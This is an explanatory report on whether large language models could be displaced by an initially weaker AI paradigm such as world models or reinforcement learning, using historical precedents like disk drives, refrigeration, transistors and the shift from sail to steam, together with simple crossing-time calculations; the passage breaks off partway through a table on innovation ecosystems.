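# Whether today's leading AI paradigm will be displaced by an initially weaker one, and what historical precedents show

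## What it would mean for a leading AI paradigm to be displaced

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn by predicting text, and since the early 2020s they have been the leading approach to building general-purpose AI. Some researchers expect a different approach, one that performs worse than LLMs today, to overtake them. Part of the case is historical, since established technologies have often lost their place to rivals that began weaker. Others expect LLMs to keep their place, either as they are or by incorporating whatever is useful in the rival.

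Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and was once chief AI scientist at Meta, is probably the best-known advocate of replacing the leading paradigm. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which predict how the world will change after a given action. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, published in November by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his calculation comparing a model's training data with what a child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word). At three bytes each, that is roughly 100 terabytes, or nearly all the text publicly available online. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in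 about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a similar total. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The comparison counts raw bytes rather than useful information, and it is weaker against models that also train on images and video.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that LLMs still improve with scale, and that the leading AI companies will not risk much on alternatives while this lasts. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals, after which progress will resume from where it left off. LLMs are certainly still improving. Google has released four new versions of Gemini in recent months, and the head of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, credits part of the advance to AI models that help develop their successors, as Mathur (2026) reports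 in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

Whether LLMs will be displaced is a separate question from whether they can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though much of this debate is about the second. LLMs could fall short of AGI and remain the leading paradigm for decades because nobody finds anything better, or they could reach AGI and then be displaced by a successor, perhaps one they helped design. In *A Bear Case*, a much-discussed forecast on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis (2025) expects that none of the known ways of improving AI will suffice for AGI, but that they will continue to bring progress.

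### Neural networks, transformers and scaling

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. To train the network, developers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, and slightly adjust the weights (also called parameters) to reduce the error. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units.

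An LLM is a neural network pretrained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. It generates sentences and whole documents by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. After pretraining, developers refine the model using human ratings of its answers and, increasingly, training on coding and mathematics tasks that a program can check.

Nearly all of today's LLMs use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention, in which the network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. In the sentence "The inspectors closed the bridge because it had cracks", the network can use a lot of information from "bridge" and very little from "inspectors" when it processes the token "it".

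Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, more text and more computation. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the AI news site Transformer surveyed both sides of the debate over whether scaling is enough and found little hard evidence that it will stop working any time soon.

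### How much has to change

People who say that AI needs a new paradigm can mean very different amounts of change. Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks go back to the 1950s and networks with several layers to 1967. Modern deep learning branches off around 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots refined by human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. All of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor. On this picture, the useful question about a successor is how far back its common ancestor with them lies.

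Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one. He reads LeCun as expecting a successor from within deep learning that is not an LLM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, would go further back and combine deep learning with something else. (To the question in the title of his essay, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answers "Probably so".)

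The tree has one branch point for both the transformer and the LLM. Separating them helps when asking about displacement, because either could be displaced while the other remains in use. A language model can use a different architecture, and researchers have trained transformers on board-game moves and driving directions instead of ordinary prose. Training method should also have its own level.

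| Level of "paradigm" | What holds the place now | What a successor would change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The transformer, with attention | The internal wiring; the model could still be an LLM |
| Training method | Text prediction, then human feedback and practice on checkable tasks | What the network learns from, and in what order |
| LLMs as a class | Models that owe most of their abilities to predicting text | The main source of ability, for example prediction of physical events |
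| Deep learning | Many-layered networks that learn by adjusting weights | The use of such networks as the core of the system |

### Where one technology ends and another begins

The same difficulty comes up with ordinary products. *Demystifying Disruption*, by the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis (2010), defines a technology as a platform that rests on its own scientific principle, on which firms make products for a particular market. Incandescent, fluorescent and LED lighting are three technologies. Replacing a carbide filament with a tungsten one is a component innovation within incandescence, and the compact fluorescent bulb is a design innovation within fluorescence. No matter how much such innovations improve a product, the technology is the same as long as its scientific principle is unchanged.

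AI has no principles as distinct as those of a hot filament and a glowing gas, which clearly involve different physics. With AI, we first have to choose the level at which to compare approaches, then ask whether the basic idea at that level has changed. This test gives a clear answer in only some cases.

A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success) to work through a long series of steps before it answers. The architecture can stay the same, and most of what the model knows still comes from pretraining on human text, as Transformer notes. Adding reinforcement learning to LLMs is a case of absorption, in which the incumbent takes over part of a rival approach and becomes a hybrid. Reinforcement learning was a rival, since DeepMind largely built its early research on it, and it may become one again. David Silver,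 who led that work, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a startup that wants to get intelligence from trial and error without imitating human data. If Silver's systems came to outperform LLMs, they would displace LLMs as a class, even though reasoning models also use reinforcement learning.

Other developers replace some of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which process the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. The resulting model still predicts text, so the change doesn't displace LLMs as a class. It seems fair to call the architecture a hybrid as long as the model needs its remaining attention layers. If developers could remove those too without making the model worse, the transformer would have been displaced, even though the product would look the same to its users.

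The hardest of these cases is a language model inside a larger system. Yuan Cao, co-founder of the startup Unreasonable Labs, wants to join LLMs to symbolic procedures, which manipulate explicit concepts. A commenter on *A Bear Case* proposes something similar, comparing an LLM to the brain's posterior cortex. On this view, the LLM itself need not improve, but it needs other parts to stay on task, learn from a single experience and make better decisions. If a system like this won, both Marcus and the people who bet on LLMs could claim to have been right. One way to settle the matter beforehand is to ask how the system would perform with a much weaker LLM. If performance collapsed, the LLM would have kept its place as part of a hybrid. If performance barely changed, the LLM would be only an interface, and "displacement" would be the better word.

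Change can also come through many small steps. Another commenter on the same post points to a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 21 separate innovations, touching nearly every part of the model, cut the training time by a factor of 15. Someone else there suggests that enough gradual progress could eventually count as a new architecture. Under Sood and Tellis's definition, it would not unless the principle changed along the way. Ruthenis thinks the decisive advance may be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or "a completely novel neurosymbolic approach" (one that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning). A slight tweak would count as keeping the current paradigm under almost any definition, so his forecast could come true without LLMs being displaced.

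### Lower attacks and three kinds of displacement

The popular term "disruptive technology" means a weak newcomer that wins, and critics complain that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. Sood and Tellis replace it with terms that can be applied as soon as a challenger enters the market. Their primary dimension is the measure of performance that matters most to mainstream users, such as capacity for computer storage or resolution for monitors. Other measures, such as the compactness of LCD monitors, are secondary dimensions. A challenger makes a lower attack if, at entry, it performs worse than the incumbent on the primary dimension, and an upper attack if it performs better. The claim that something weak today will overtake LLMs is a claim about lower attacks.

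Displacement can then happen in three places:

- In performance, when the challenger passes the incumbent on the primary dimension. This moment is the crossing.
- In use, when products based on the challenger together hold a larger share of the market than products based on the incumbent.
- Among firms, when a firm that uses the challenger gains a larger market share than the largest firm selling the most widely used technology.

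One kind of displacement can happen without the others. When Sood and Tellis wrote, incandescent lamps still dominated sales, although other lamps had long outperformed them. And if the largest established firm has the foresight to take the lead in the challenging technology too, it keeps its position among firms. This could easily happen in AI, where LLMs might lose their lead in performance and use while the same few companies stay ahead. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all begun work on world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures.

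The primary dimension of AI is less clear. For most people who pay for LLMs, it is presumably something like the quality of writing, programming and other office work, where world models hardly compete yet. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, described them to Transformer as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". In driving, though, LLMs are not the incumbent, since a different kind of model steers Waymo's taxis. Robotics is a separate market, so a world model that came to dominate it would displace LLMs only if it then took over the work that people now give to LLMs.

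### The argument from precedent

LeCun and Marcus argue mainly from what LLMs lack. The argument from precedent needs no view about how intelligence works, and it runs as follows:

1. Challengers that begin weaker often overtake incumbent technologies.
2. LLMs are an incumbent in the same sense as the technologies in those cases.
3. Suitable challengers exist, which rest on a different principle and could come to serve the same need.
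4. So some challenger will probably displace LLMs.

"Often", in premise 1, could refer to the share of weak challengers that win or to the share of incumbents that eventually lose to one. These shares can differ widely. If an incumbent faced ten challengers, each with an independent 10% chance of success, any given challenger would probably fail, but the incumbent would have about a 65% chance of losing to at least one. Evidence that most challengers fail therefore doesn't show that LLMs are safe. Nor is the eventual fall of most incumbents a good reason to back any particular rival. The next three sections test premise 1 by examining how a weaker technology overtakes a stronger one, why some incumbents hold out, and how often each happens. Sood and Tellis judge the popular theory to be exaggerated on the last question.

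One objection to premise 2 is that LLMs, unlike light bulbs, are software, so their developers may be able to incorporate a rival's method into the next model quickly. The closest available check on this objection is AI's own earlier changes of method, which this report covers after the general historical record. It then discusses premise 3 in two sections on the present challengers, one on alternatives to the current architecture and one on alternatives to LLMs as a class.

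People often add two claims to the conclusion, that displacement will come soon and that it will be sudden. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, comes close to holding both. He expects superintelligence from a paradigm unlike LLMs in "probably 5–25 years", and thinks that once this paradigm does anything impressive, it will be perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare among technologies with great profit potential. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post objects that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. Alexander sees a 25% chance of a shift as big as the LLM or deep learning within three to five years, but he expects progress to continue afterwards at about the old rate. Since displacement could come soon without being sudden, this report covers timing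 and suddenness in separate sections, and the last section returns to the conclusion in 4.

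## How an initially weaker technology overtakes a stronger one

Most claims that a weak newcomer can beat an established technology draw on two theories from business research. In *Innovation* (1986), the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster argued that the incumbent runs short of room to improve while the challenger still has plenty. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard's Clayton Christensen described a different route, in which the incumbent may have room left but is already better than most customers need. Popular accounts conflate the two as "disruption", but Christensen's challenger can win without ever surpassing the incumbent's performance.

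### S-curves

Foster's theory describes how a technology's performance responds to the effort put into improving it. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) restates his reasoning. At first nobody knows which designs will work, so researchers spend most of their effort on experiments, many of which fail, and measured performance hardly rises. Once they have learned enough to concentrate on the promising designs, the same effort brings much larger gains. Eventually the gains shrink again because the technology is approaching a limit set by physics or its own architecture. A graph of performance against effort therefore looks like a stretched-out S.

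The usual equation for such a curve is the logistic, dP/dE = rP(1 − P/L), where P is performance, E is effort, L is the limit and r is a constant. While P is a small fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1, and performance grows by a nearly constant percentage for each unit of effort. At half the limit that percentage has halved, and at nine tenths of the limit it is a tenth of what it was. (Few technologies improve this smoothly, as Sood and Tellis found.)

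Suppose the incumbent is on the flat upper part of its curve, and a challenger with a much higher limit is at the bottom of its own. For some years, a million dollars of research buys more immediate improvement in the incumbent, so anyone who compares short-term returns will fund the incumbent. Once the challenger reaches the steep part of its curve, the same money improves it more, and some time later it overtakes the incumbent.

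One S-curve can succeed another while the same firms stay in charge, and Christensen's study of the disk-drive industry includes a fairly clear example. A drive stores data by magnetizing tiny spots on a spinning disk, and one measure of progress is how many bits fit into a square inch. Drives with ferrite heads and disks coated with iron-oxide particles went from 1 to 20 megabits per square inch between 1976 and 1989, then began to level off. Manufacturers moved to thin-metal-film heads and disks, and then to magneto-resistive heads. Established firms led throughout. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film heads. Of about sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to start with such heads, and all four failed commercially.

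The curve is harder to use for forecasting, because nobody knows in advance where the limit is. Manufacturers thought ferrite heads were nearing their limit as early as 1965, more than twenty years before progress slowed. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Christensen found that S-curves described the industry as a whole reasonably well but were a poor guide for a single firm. Some firms got far more performance out of the old components than others did, so the curve flattened at different heights for different firms. He also suggested that progress could slow because a firm expects a technology to mature and stops investing in it.

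Gans and colleagues turn this into a general objection. If the shape of the S-curve is a fact about the technology, a firm's strategy shouldn't affect it. But the standard explanation of the shape depends on a strategic choice, which is when people stop exploring and start exploiting what they have learned. Gans and colleagues instead treat the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes, with the firm's choices determining which one occurs. They even claim that strategy, rather than physics, limits performance in the long run. That seems too strong for a technology like the incandescent bulb, but the weaker point applies to AI. A plateau in one company's LLMs would be weak evidence that LLMs as a class were near a limit. And if enough researchers believed in a plateau and left for other approaches, they could cause one.

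### Good enough for the main market

Christensen's mechanism starts from customers. Sood and Tellis reduce it to a market with two groups, a mainstream that cares most about the primary dimension and a niche that cares most about something else, such as small size. It then works as follows:

1. The challenger enters with worse performance on the primary dimension and better performance on the secondary one. Mainstream customers reject it, and the niche buys it.
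2. Sales to the niche pay for further development, and the challenger improves on the primary dimension too.
3. The incumbent also improves, faster than mainstream customers' needs grow, until it offers more than they can use. This is overshoot.
4. The challenger's performance on the primary dimension reaches the level that mainstream customers need. It is still behind the incumbent, but the difference no longer matters to them, and the challenger's other advantages now decide the purchase.

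An initially weaker technology can overtake a stronger one without any change in customers' tastes, as long as both improve and customers' needs grow more slowly than performance does.

In Foster's theory a challenger has to outperform the incumbent, but in Christensen's it only has to meet customers' needs. Suppose most customers need 100 units of capacity, the incumbent offers 300, and the challenger offers 110 in a box a quarter of the size. The challenger is far behind on an S-curve graph, yet most customers have a reason to switch because the smaller box has all the capacity they need.

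An established firm could in principle develop the challenging technology itself, but Christensen argues that good management stops it from doing so. The firm asks its best customers what they want, and they ask for more of the primary dimension, so a market too new to have measurable demand looks like a distraction. *Does Technology Disruption Always Mean Industry Disruption?* (Vaishnav, 2008) presents a computer simulation of this dilemma in which each firm has a fixed amount of attention and money. When the established firm starts to work on the secondary dimension, it has less left for the primary one, which its current customers are paying for. It is difficult to judge when to shift resources and how many to shift.

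A weaker technology can take this route only if the leading one has overshot what mainstream customers need. As long as those customers will pay for extra performance, the weaker product stays in its niche. Whether LLMs have overshot probably depends on the user. Someone who wants help with a short email may have had all the capability they need for some time, while a company that wants software to carry out a month-long engineering project would still pay for a better model. A cheaper, weaker rival could take over email help well before it could compete for such projects.

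### How long a crossing takes

Where two technologies each improve at a constant yearly rate, a short formula gives the time to the crossing. Let k be the initial gap, meaning the incumbent's performance divided by the challenger's. Let i be the incumbent's yearly improvement and c the challenger's. After t years the incumbent has grown by a factor of (1+i)^t and the challenger by (1+c)^t, and the two are equal when ((1+c)/(1+i))^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

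t = ln(k) / ln((1+c)/(1+i)).

A challenger that starts at one tenth of the incumbent's performance and improves by 60% a year against 20% therefore crosses after ln(10)/ln(1.6/1.2), or about 8 years. Other values give very different answers:

| Challenger's starting level | Challenger's yearly improvement | Incumbent's yearly improvement | Years to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 60% | 20% | 8 |
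| One hundredth | 60% | 20% | 16 |
| One tenth | 60% | 0% | 5 |
| One tenth | 60% | 40% | 17 |
| One tenth | 30% | 20% | 29 |

The initial gap matters less than the rates at which the two technologies improve, which are usually what people know least about. At the same rates of improvement, a challenger that starts a hundred times worse needs only twice as long to catch up as one that starts ten times worse. Halving the challenger's rate from 60% to 30% adds more than twenty years. The incumbent's rate also matters, and it may change. If the incumbent's developers respond to the threat by working harder, as builders of sailing ships are said to have done when steamships appeared, they can delay the crossing by a decade.

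The formula gives a crossing only if the challenger improves faster than the incumbent, and the challenger has to keep that up for the whole period. In the 8-year example, the challenger ends at 4.3 times the incumbent's starting level, which is 43 times its own starting level. If it reaches Foster's limit at only three times the incumbent's starting level, its S-curve will flatten before it reaches 4.3, and the crossing will happen only if the incumbent has stalled as well.

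Somebody also has to fund the challenger during those 8 years, while it is worse at what most people want. Electric cars show how much depends on finding the right customer. Gans and colleagues compare two start-ups that both used lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s, when these were expensive and stored little energy. Better Place targeted ordinary drivers right away and built stations where they could swap empty batteries for full ones. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and collapsed in 2013, after raising more than $1 billion. Tesla started with the Roadster, a luxury car whose buyers didn't much mind the price. Battery costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018, and by then Tesla was selling the Model 3, a sedan for the mainstream market. Investors can also fund a challenger until it improves, as Better Place's tried to do, but they may lose patience first.

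The same formula works for Christensen's mechanism if the gap k is what customers need divided by what the challenger offers, and i is the yearly growth of that need. Since needs often grow more slowly than the incumbent improves, the challenger can meet them much sooner than it could match the incumbent.

### Disk drives

A friend suggested that Christensen study disk drives because their generations come and go so quickly. He collected the specifications of every drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. The important disruptions in his data were reductions in disk diameter, from 14 inches to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5, and later from 2.5 to 1.8. Each of these smaller drives held less data at first, and capacity was what mattered most to the makers of larger computers.

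Several new firms brought out 8-inch drives between 1978 and 1980, with capacities of 10 to 40 megabytes (MB). Makers of mainframes, the large central computers, wanted 300 to 400 MB. The new firms instead sold to makers of minicomputers, which stood beside a desk and had no room for the 14-inch drives used in mainframes. These customers paid more per megabyte to get a smaller drive. The capacity they needed grew by about 25% a year, while the drive makers increased capacity by more than 40% a year. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives held enough for the cheaper mainframes and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives.

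At that point the smaller drives still held much less than a typical mainframe used. Christensen puts typical use at about 130 MB in 1974, growing by 15% a year, which gives roughly 600 MB by 1985. A drive that started at 40 MB in 1980 and grew by 40% a year would have held a little over 200 MB by 1985. The 14-inch drives lost the bottom of their market first, and their makers began to fail years before the smaller drives could meet average needs.

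The next size down repeated the pattern. Christensen compares typical drives of 1981:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Seagate introduced the smaller 5.25-inch drive in 1980. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want it, but it suited desktop personal computers, which were just appearing. Seagate and the firms that followed it found this use by trial and error, selling to whoever would buy.

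These figures can be used to test roughly how much the two theories differ. The capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew about 50% a year, against over 40% for 8-inch drives. Starting from a sixfold gap, the formula gives 26 years or more for the smaller drive to pass the larger one. But minicomputer makers in 1980 needed only 40 to 60 MB, and their needs grew 25% a year, so the smaller drive would meet them in about eight to ten years. It didn't have to pass the 8-inch drive first, and it did move into minicomputers and mainframes once its capacity met their needs.

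Seagate was in turn slow to adopt the 3.5-inch drive. In early 1985 its engineers showed working prototypes to its customers, desktop computer makers who wanted 40 to 60 MB for their next machines. The prototypes held 20 MB and cost more per megabyte, so Seagate cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, a new firm with former Seagate employees, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 for portable computers, whose makers cared about weight, ruggedness and power consumption. Conner took in $113 million in its first year, nearly all of it from Compaq. Seagate entered the market in 1988, when 3.5-inch drives reached the capacity that desktop computers needed. By then the industry had sold almost $750 million worth of them.

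The 2.5-inch drive also held less than its predecessor, but it didn't displace the established firms. By then, the customers for 3.5-inch drives were makers of portable computers, who wanted something even smaller. Conner, an established supplier, made the smaller drives for them and had 95% of the 2.5-inch market by the end of 1990. Prairietek, the newcomer that had introduced the 2.5-inch drive, went bankrupt the next year. Whether a lower-capacity drive is disruptive depends on whether the established firms' existing customers want what it is good at.

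The changes in size hurt disk drive makers. Of the 17 companies that made drives in 1976, only IBM's operation survived to 1995. Yet Sood and Tellis would count the smaller formats as design innovations within a single technology, because all the drives recorded magnetically on a spinning disk. Christensen's best-documented case is therefore closer to a change of AI architecture than to the displacement of LLMs as a class. Critics have also questioned how representative his cases are.

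### Harvested ice and mechanical refrigeration

In the nineteenth century, Americans cut ice from frozen lakes and rivers in winter, stored it in insulated icehouses and shipped it wherever people needed cooling. Mechanical refrigeration was a different technology, in which a machine compresses a vapor and then lets it expand, drawing heat from its surroundings.

Machine-made ice cost more than natural ice only in some places. *Ice, Ice Baby* (2013), a blog post on the history of the trade, says the machines were neither cheap nor efficient enough to compete where water froze every winter. In the South, natural ice cost $20 to $75 a ton on arrival, according to Farm Collector's *The Ice Industry*, so only the very wealthy could buy it. New Orleans got its first ice plant in 1868, and EDUCAUSE's *The Dynamics of Innovation* puts the plant's price at around $35 a ton, substantially below that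 of natural ice. In the crossing formula, k was below 1 in New Orleans from the start, but presumably far above 1 in New England.

The niche was geographic, and it grew. By 1889 there were well over 200 ice plants, most of them in the South, and natural ice from New England was losing that market. Overseas customers such as Calcutta also began making their own ice. In the North, the early buyers of refrigeration machines were businesses that needed steady cooling. Breweries and storehouses started using the machines in the 1880s, according to Chicago Public Library's *Ice, Continued*.

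The threat to natural ice was not obvious from its sales. Northern ice merchants kept improving how they cut, stored and distributed it, and their largest harvest, according to EDUCAUSE, was 25 million tons in 1886, 18 years after the New Orleans plant opened. By 1914, plants were making more ice than harvesters cut, 26 million tons compared with 24 million, according to the Antique Ice Tool Museum's *Timeline*. If the two sources counted the same way, the 1914 harvest was only 1 million tons below the record, so plants had taken most of the growth in the market before they took much of the harvesters' existing business.

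Falling costs were only part of the reason manufactured ice overtook natural ice. Warm winters ruined some natural ice harvests and left buyers short, a problem ice plants could prevent. Consumers at first preferred natural ice because they thought it was cleaner and lasted longer, according to the farming blog Agro-Insight. But as lakes and rivers became polluted, people began to worry that natural ice was unsafe. The challenger therefore gained partly because the incumbent got worse and customers began to care about one of its weaknesses, which neither theory covers in much detail.

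Ice plants had overtaken harvested ice, but home refrigerators replaced them fairly soon. Relatively cheap electric refrigerators, which used the same principle as the plants in a smaller machine, went on sale in 1923, and a household that owned one no longer had to buy ice. The natural ice trade collapsed in the 1930s. Ice deliveries continued into the 1950s, until most families had a refrigerator.

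### Vacuum tubes and transistors

In the first half of the twentieth century, radios, telephone amplifiers and early computers relied on vacuum tubes, glass bulbs in which a heated filament releases electrons and a charged grid controls their flow. In December 1947, Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor, which does the same job in a small piece of solid semiconductor. Joseph Bower and Christensen used the transistor as an example of a disruptive technology in a 1995 article, according to *DTACK REVISITED*, a commentary on their argument.

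Early transistors were worse than tubes in several ways that mattered to makers of radios and televisions. They handled much less power, cost several times as much, and behaved erratically when hot. Ordinary types worked only at low frequencies, up to a few megahertz. But transistors were tiny, needed no time to warm up, and could run for a long time on a small battery.

The frequency limit largely explains the order in which transistors entered different markets. A hearing aid only has to amplify sound, at up to a few thousand cycles a second, and its wearer has to carry the batteries. Sonotone began selling a hearing aid with one transistor and two miniature tubes at the end of 1952, and all-transistor models followed in 1953. AM radio needs about one megahertz. The Regency TR-1, a pocket radio with four transistors, went on sale in 1954 for $49.95. A table radio with tubes was cheaper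 and sounded better, but it didn't fit in a pocket. FM radio and television needed transistors that worked at around a hundred megahertz or more, which Bell Labs achieved in the laboratory in the mid-1950s with a new manufacturing process. The American military and the telephone system were also important early customers, and they cared more about size and reliability than price.

In computing, transistors eventually replaced vacuum tubes completely, as Foster's theory predicts. In 1959 IBM delivered the 7090, a version of its 709 computer that used transistors instead of tubes and calculated about six times as fast. Transistors had therefore overtaken tubes in large computers within 12 years of the transistor's invention. Television makers took longer to switch, and many color sets still contained tubes in the early 1970s. Transistors still haven't fully replaced tubes in devices that must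 produce a lot of power at a high frequency. Most kitchen microwave ovens, for example, contain a magnetron, which is a vacuum tube.

The established vacuum tube makers RCA, General Electric and Raytheon were all producing transistors by the early 1950s. But they lost the lead in semiconductors during the following decade to Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola, none of which had a large tube business to protect.

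## Why some established technologies keep their position

The magnetron is still used in microwave ovens because no other device makes so much microwave power so cheaply. Other incumbents have held far larger markets, sometimes for decades after experts had picked their successor. Occasionally the successor didn't work, but in the better-documented cases it worked well, sometimes better than the incumbent, so something other than technical failure must explain why the incumbent kept its position.

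### Sail and steam

Steamships were carrying cargo by the 1820s, yet owners were still ordering large sailing ships in the 1880s. In *The Shift from Sailing Ships to Steamships, 1850–1890* (1971), the economic historian C. Knick Harley explained the long overlap mainly by the cost of carrying coal. Unlike a sailing ship, a steamer needed coal, which its owner had to buy and which took up cargo space. Longer voyages required more of it. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a page on the history of transport, concludes that sailing ships remained the sensible choice beyond a certain distance.

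Suppose a steamer holds 1,000 tons of coal and cargo together, burns a ton of coal every 10 miles, and needs 700 tons of paying cargo to match what sailing ships charge. It can spare 300 tons for coal, so it competes on voyages of up to 3,000 miles. An engine that burns half as much coal extends this to 6,000 miles, and slightly more because the owner's fuel bill also falls. As engines improved, steamers could compete on longer voyages, and sail lost its routes roughly in order of length, starting with short European routes and later the North Atlantic. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, brought India within steam's range early because it cut the distance from London to Bombay by about 40% and sailing ships could hardly use it. Sailing ships lasted longest on the routes to Australia and the Pacific coast of the Americas. On Harley's account, owners kept ordering them for those routes because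 sail was still cheaper there.

*From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) found the same pattern in nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915, recorded in a local paper's shipping news. In 1860 almost all steamers from European ports had come about 500 kilometers. By 1880 steamers were common on routes of 2,000 to 4,000 kilometers. Steam cut travel time by 70% in a simple comparison and by 61% after adjusting for owners' tendency to put steamers where speed mattered. A faster ship makes more voyages with the same hull and crew, and this saving paid for the coal. The paper calculates that a steamer as slow as a sailing ship would have cost more than twice as much to run and could not have competed.

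Steamers made up nearly half of the ships arriving in Barcelona by the 1870s and over 80% by 1910, 85 years after the first steamer in the data. These counts understate steam's share of tonnage. By 1915 the average steamer was almost six times as large as the average sailing ship, and at those sizes 80% of arrivals would account for about 96% of the tonnage.

Steamships created work for sailing ships, which carried coal to the stations where steamers refueled on long routes. *The Collier Problem*, an article in Mystic Seaport Museum's journal *Mainsheet*, cites an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing ships to supply coal for 50 steamers. Anyone judging sail's prospects by the demand for sailing ships would have seen this as a good sign, even though the demand depended on steam.

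### Whether the threat made sail better

The "sailing ship effect" is the idea that an established technology improves faster because a new one threatens it. Sailing ships did improve in the nineteenth century, but historians disagree about whether competition from steamships was the reason.

Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, concluded that the effect is missing from the case it is named after, since sailing ships modernized before steam was an effective competitor. Some of the speeds that Galofré-Vilà and colleagues collect from other studies fit this timing. The median speed of Royal Navy ships rose from about 4 knots around 1780 to roughly 6 by the late 1820s, when steamers were no threat on the open ocean. In the Barcelona data, sailing speeds hardly changed during the decades of competition with steam. However, these were warships and Mediterranean coasters, not the big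 ocean traders that descriptions of the effect usually refer to. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two other cases that earlier writers had treated as model examples and found the effect in neither.

*Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about sail. It reports that a new statistical analysis of the roughly 60-year contest between sail and steam confirms the effect.

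The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody recorded "performance" directly. Damásio and Mendonça (2018), in *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics*, used the average tonnage of British sailing ships and steamships from 1814 to 1865. In a standard linear model, growth in the size of either kind of ship did not help to predict growth in the other a year later. They then sorted each year's growth into five levels, from very slow to very fast, and estimated how the levels in one year affected the chances of each level in the next. In this model, sail influenced steam, but steam had no detectable influence on sail. This is evidence against an early sailing ship effect, but it comes from about fifty yearly observations and stops in 1865, just as steam was becoming a serious rival on longer routes.

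Average tonnage would also become a less reliable measure of improvement in sailing ships after 1865. If steamers take over the short routes, where ships are small, the remaining sailing ships will be larger on average even if nobody has built a better one. An established technology can therefore appear to improve because it is no longer used for the work it did worst.

If threats make incumbent technologies improve faster, a forecaster should expect the incumbent's rate of improvement to rise once a credible challenger appears. Otherwise, the past rate is the better guide. De Liso and Filatrella (2008) built a formal model of the first case, in which developers of both technologies choose how much to spend on research, and spending on the old technology delays when the new one overtakes it.

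The crossing formula shows how large the delay could be. In the earlier example of a tenfold gap, the challenger took 8 years to catch up with an incumbent improving by 20% a year. If the incumbent improves by 35% a year instead, catching up takes ln(10)/ln(1.6/1.35), or about 13.6 years. If the incumbent's developers notice the threat only after four years and then speed up from 20% to 35%, it takes about 10.8 years in total.

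When the incumbent improves faster, the challenger must reach a higher level to overtake it, which may matter more than the delay. In the 8-year case, the challenger overtakes the incumbent at 4.3 times the incumbent's starting level. In the 13.6-year case, it must reach 58 times that level. A challenger limited to 20 times that level would overtake the incumbent in the first case but never in the second. Faster improvement can therefore prevent displacement rather than just delay it, provided that the incumbent has that much room left to improve.

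### What the challenger lacks around it

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner of Dartmouth and Rahul Kapoor of Wharton look for the causes of delay outside the two competing technologies. They note that a technology is seldom useful alone. An electric car needs charging stations and mechanics who can repair it, and a camera needs film. They call the things a technology depends on its ecosystem, and they describe any competition between an old and a new technology by two features of the ecosystem.

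The emergence challenge is whatever the new technology still lacks around it before users can get its full benefit. The extension opportunity is how much the old technology can still gain from improvements in its components and in the products people use with it. Gasoline cars, for example, went much further on a gallon once engines and fuels improved. Each feature can be small or large, which gives four combinations:

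| | Small extension opportunity for the incumbent | Large extension opportunity for the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| **Small emergence challenge** | Fastest replacement ("creative destruction"): inkjet against dot-matrix printers | Gradual replacement with long coexistence ("robust coexistence"): hybrid against gasoline cars |
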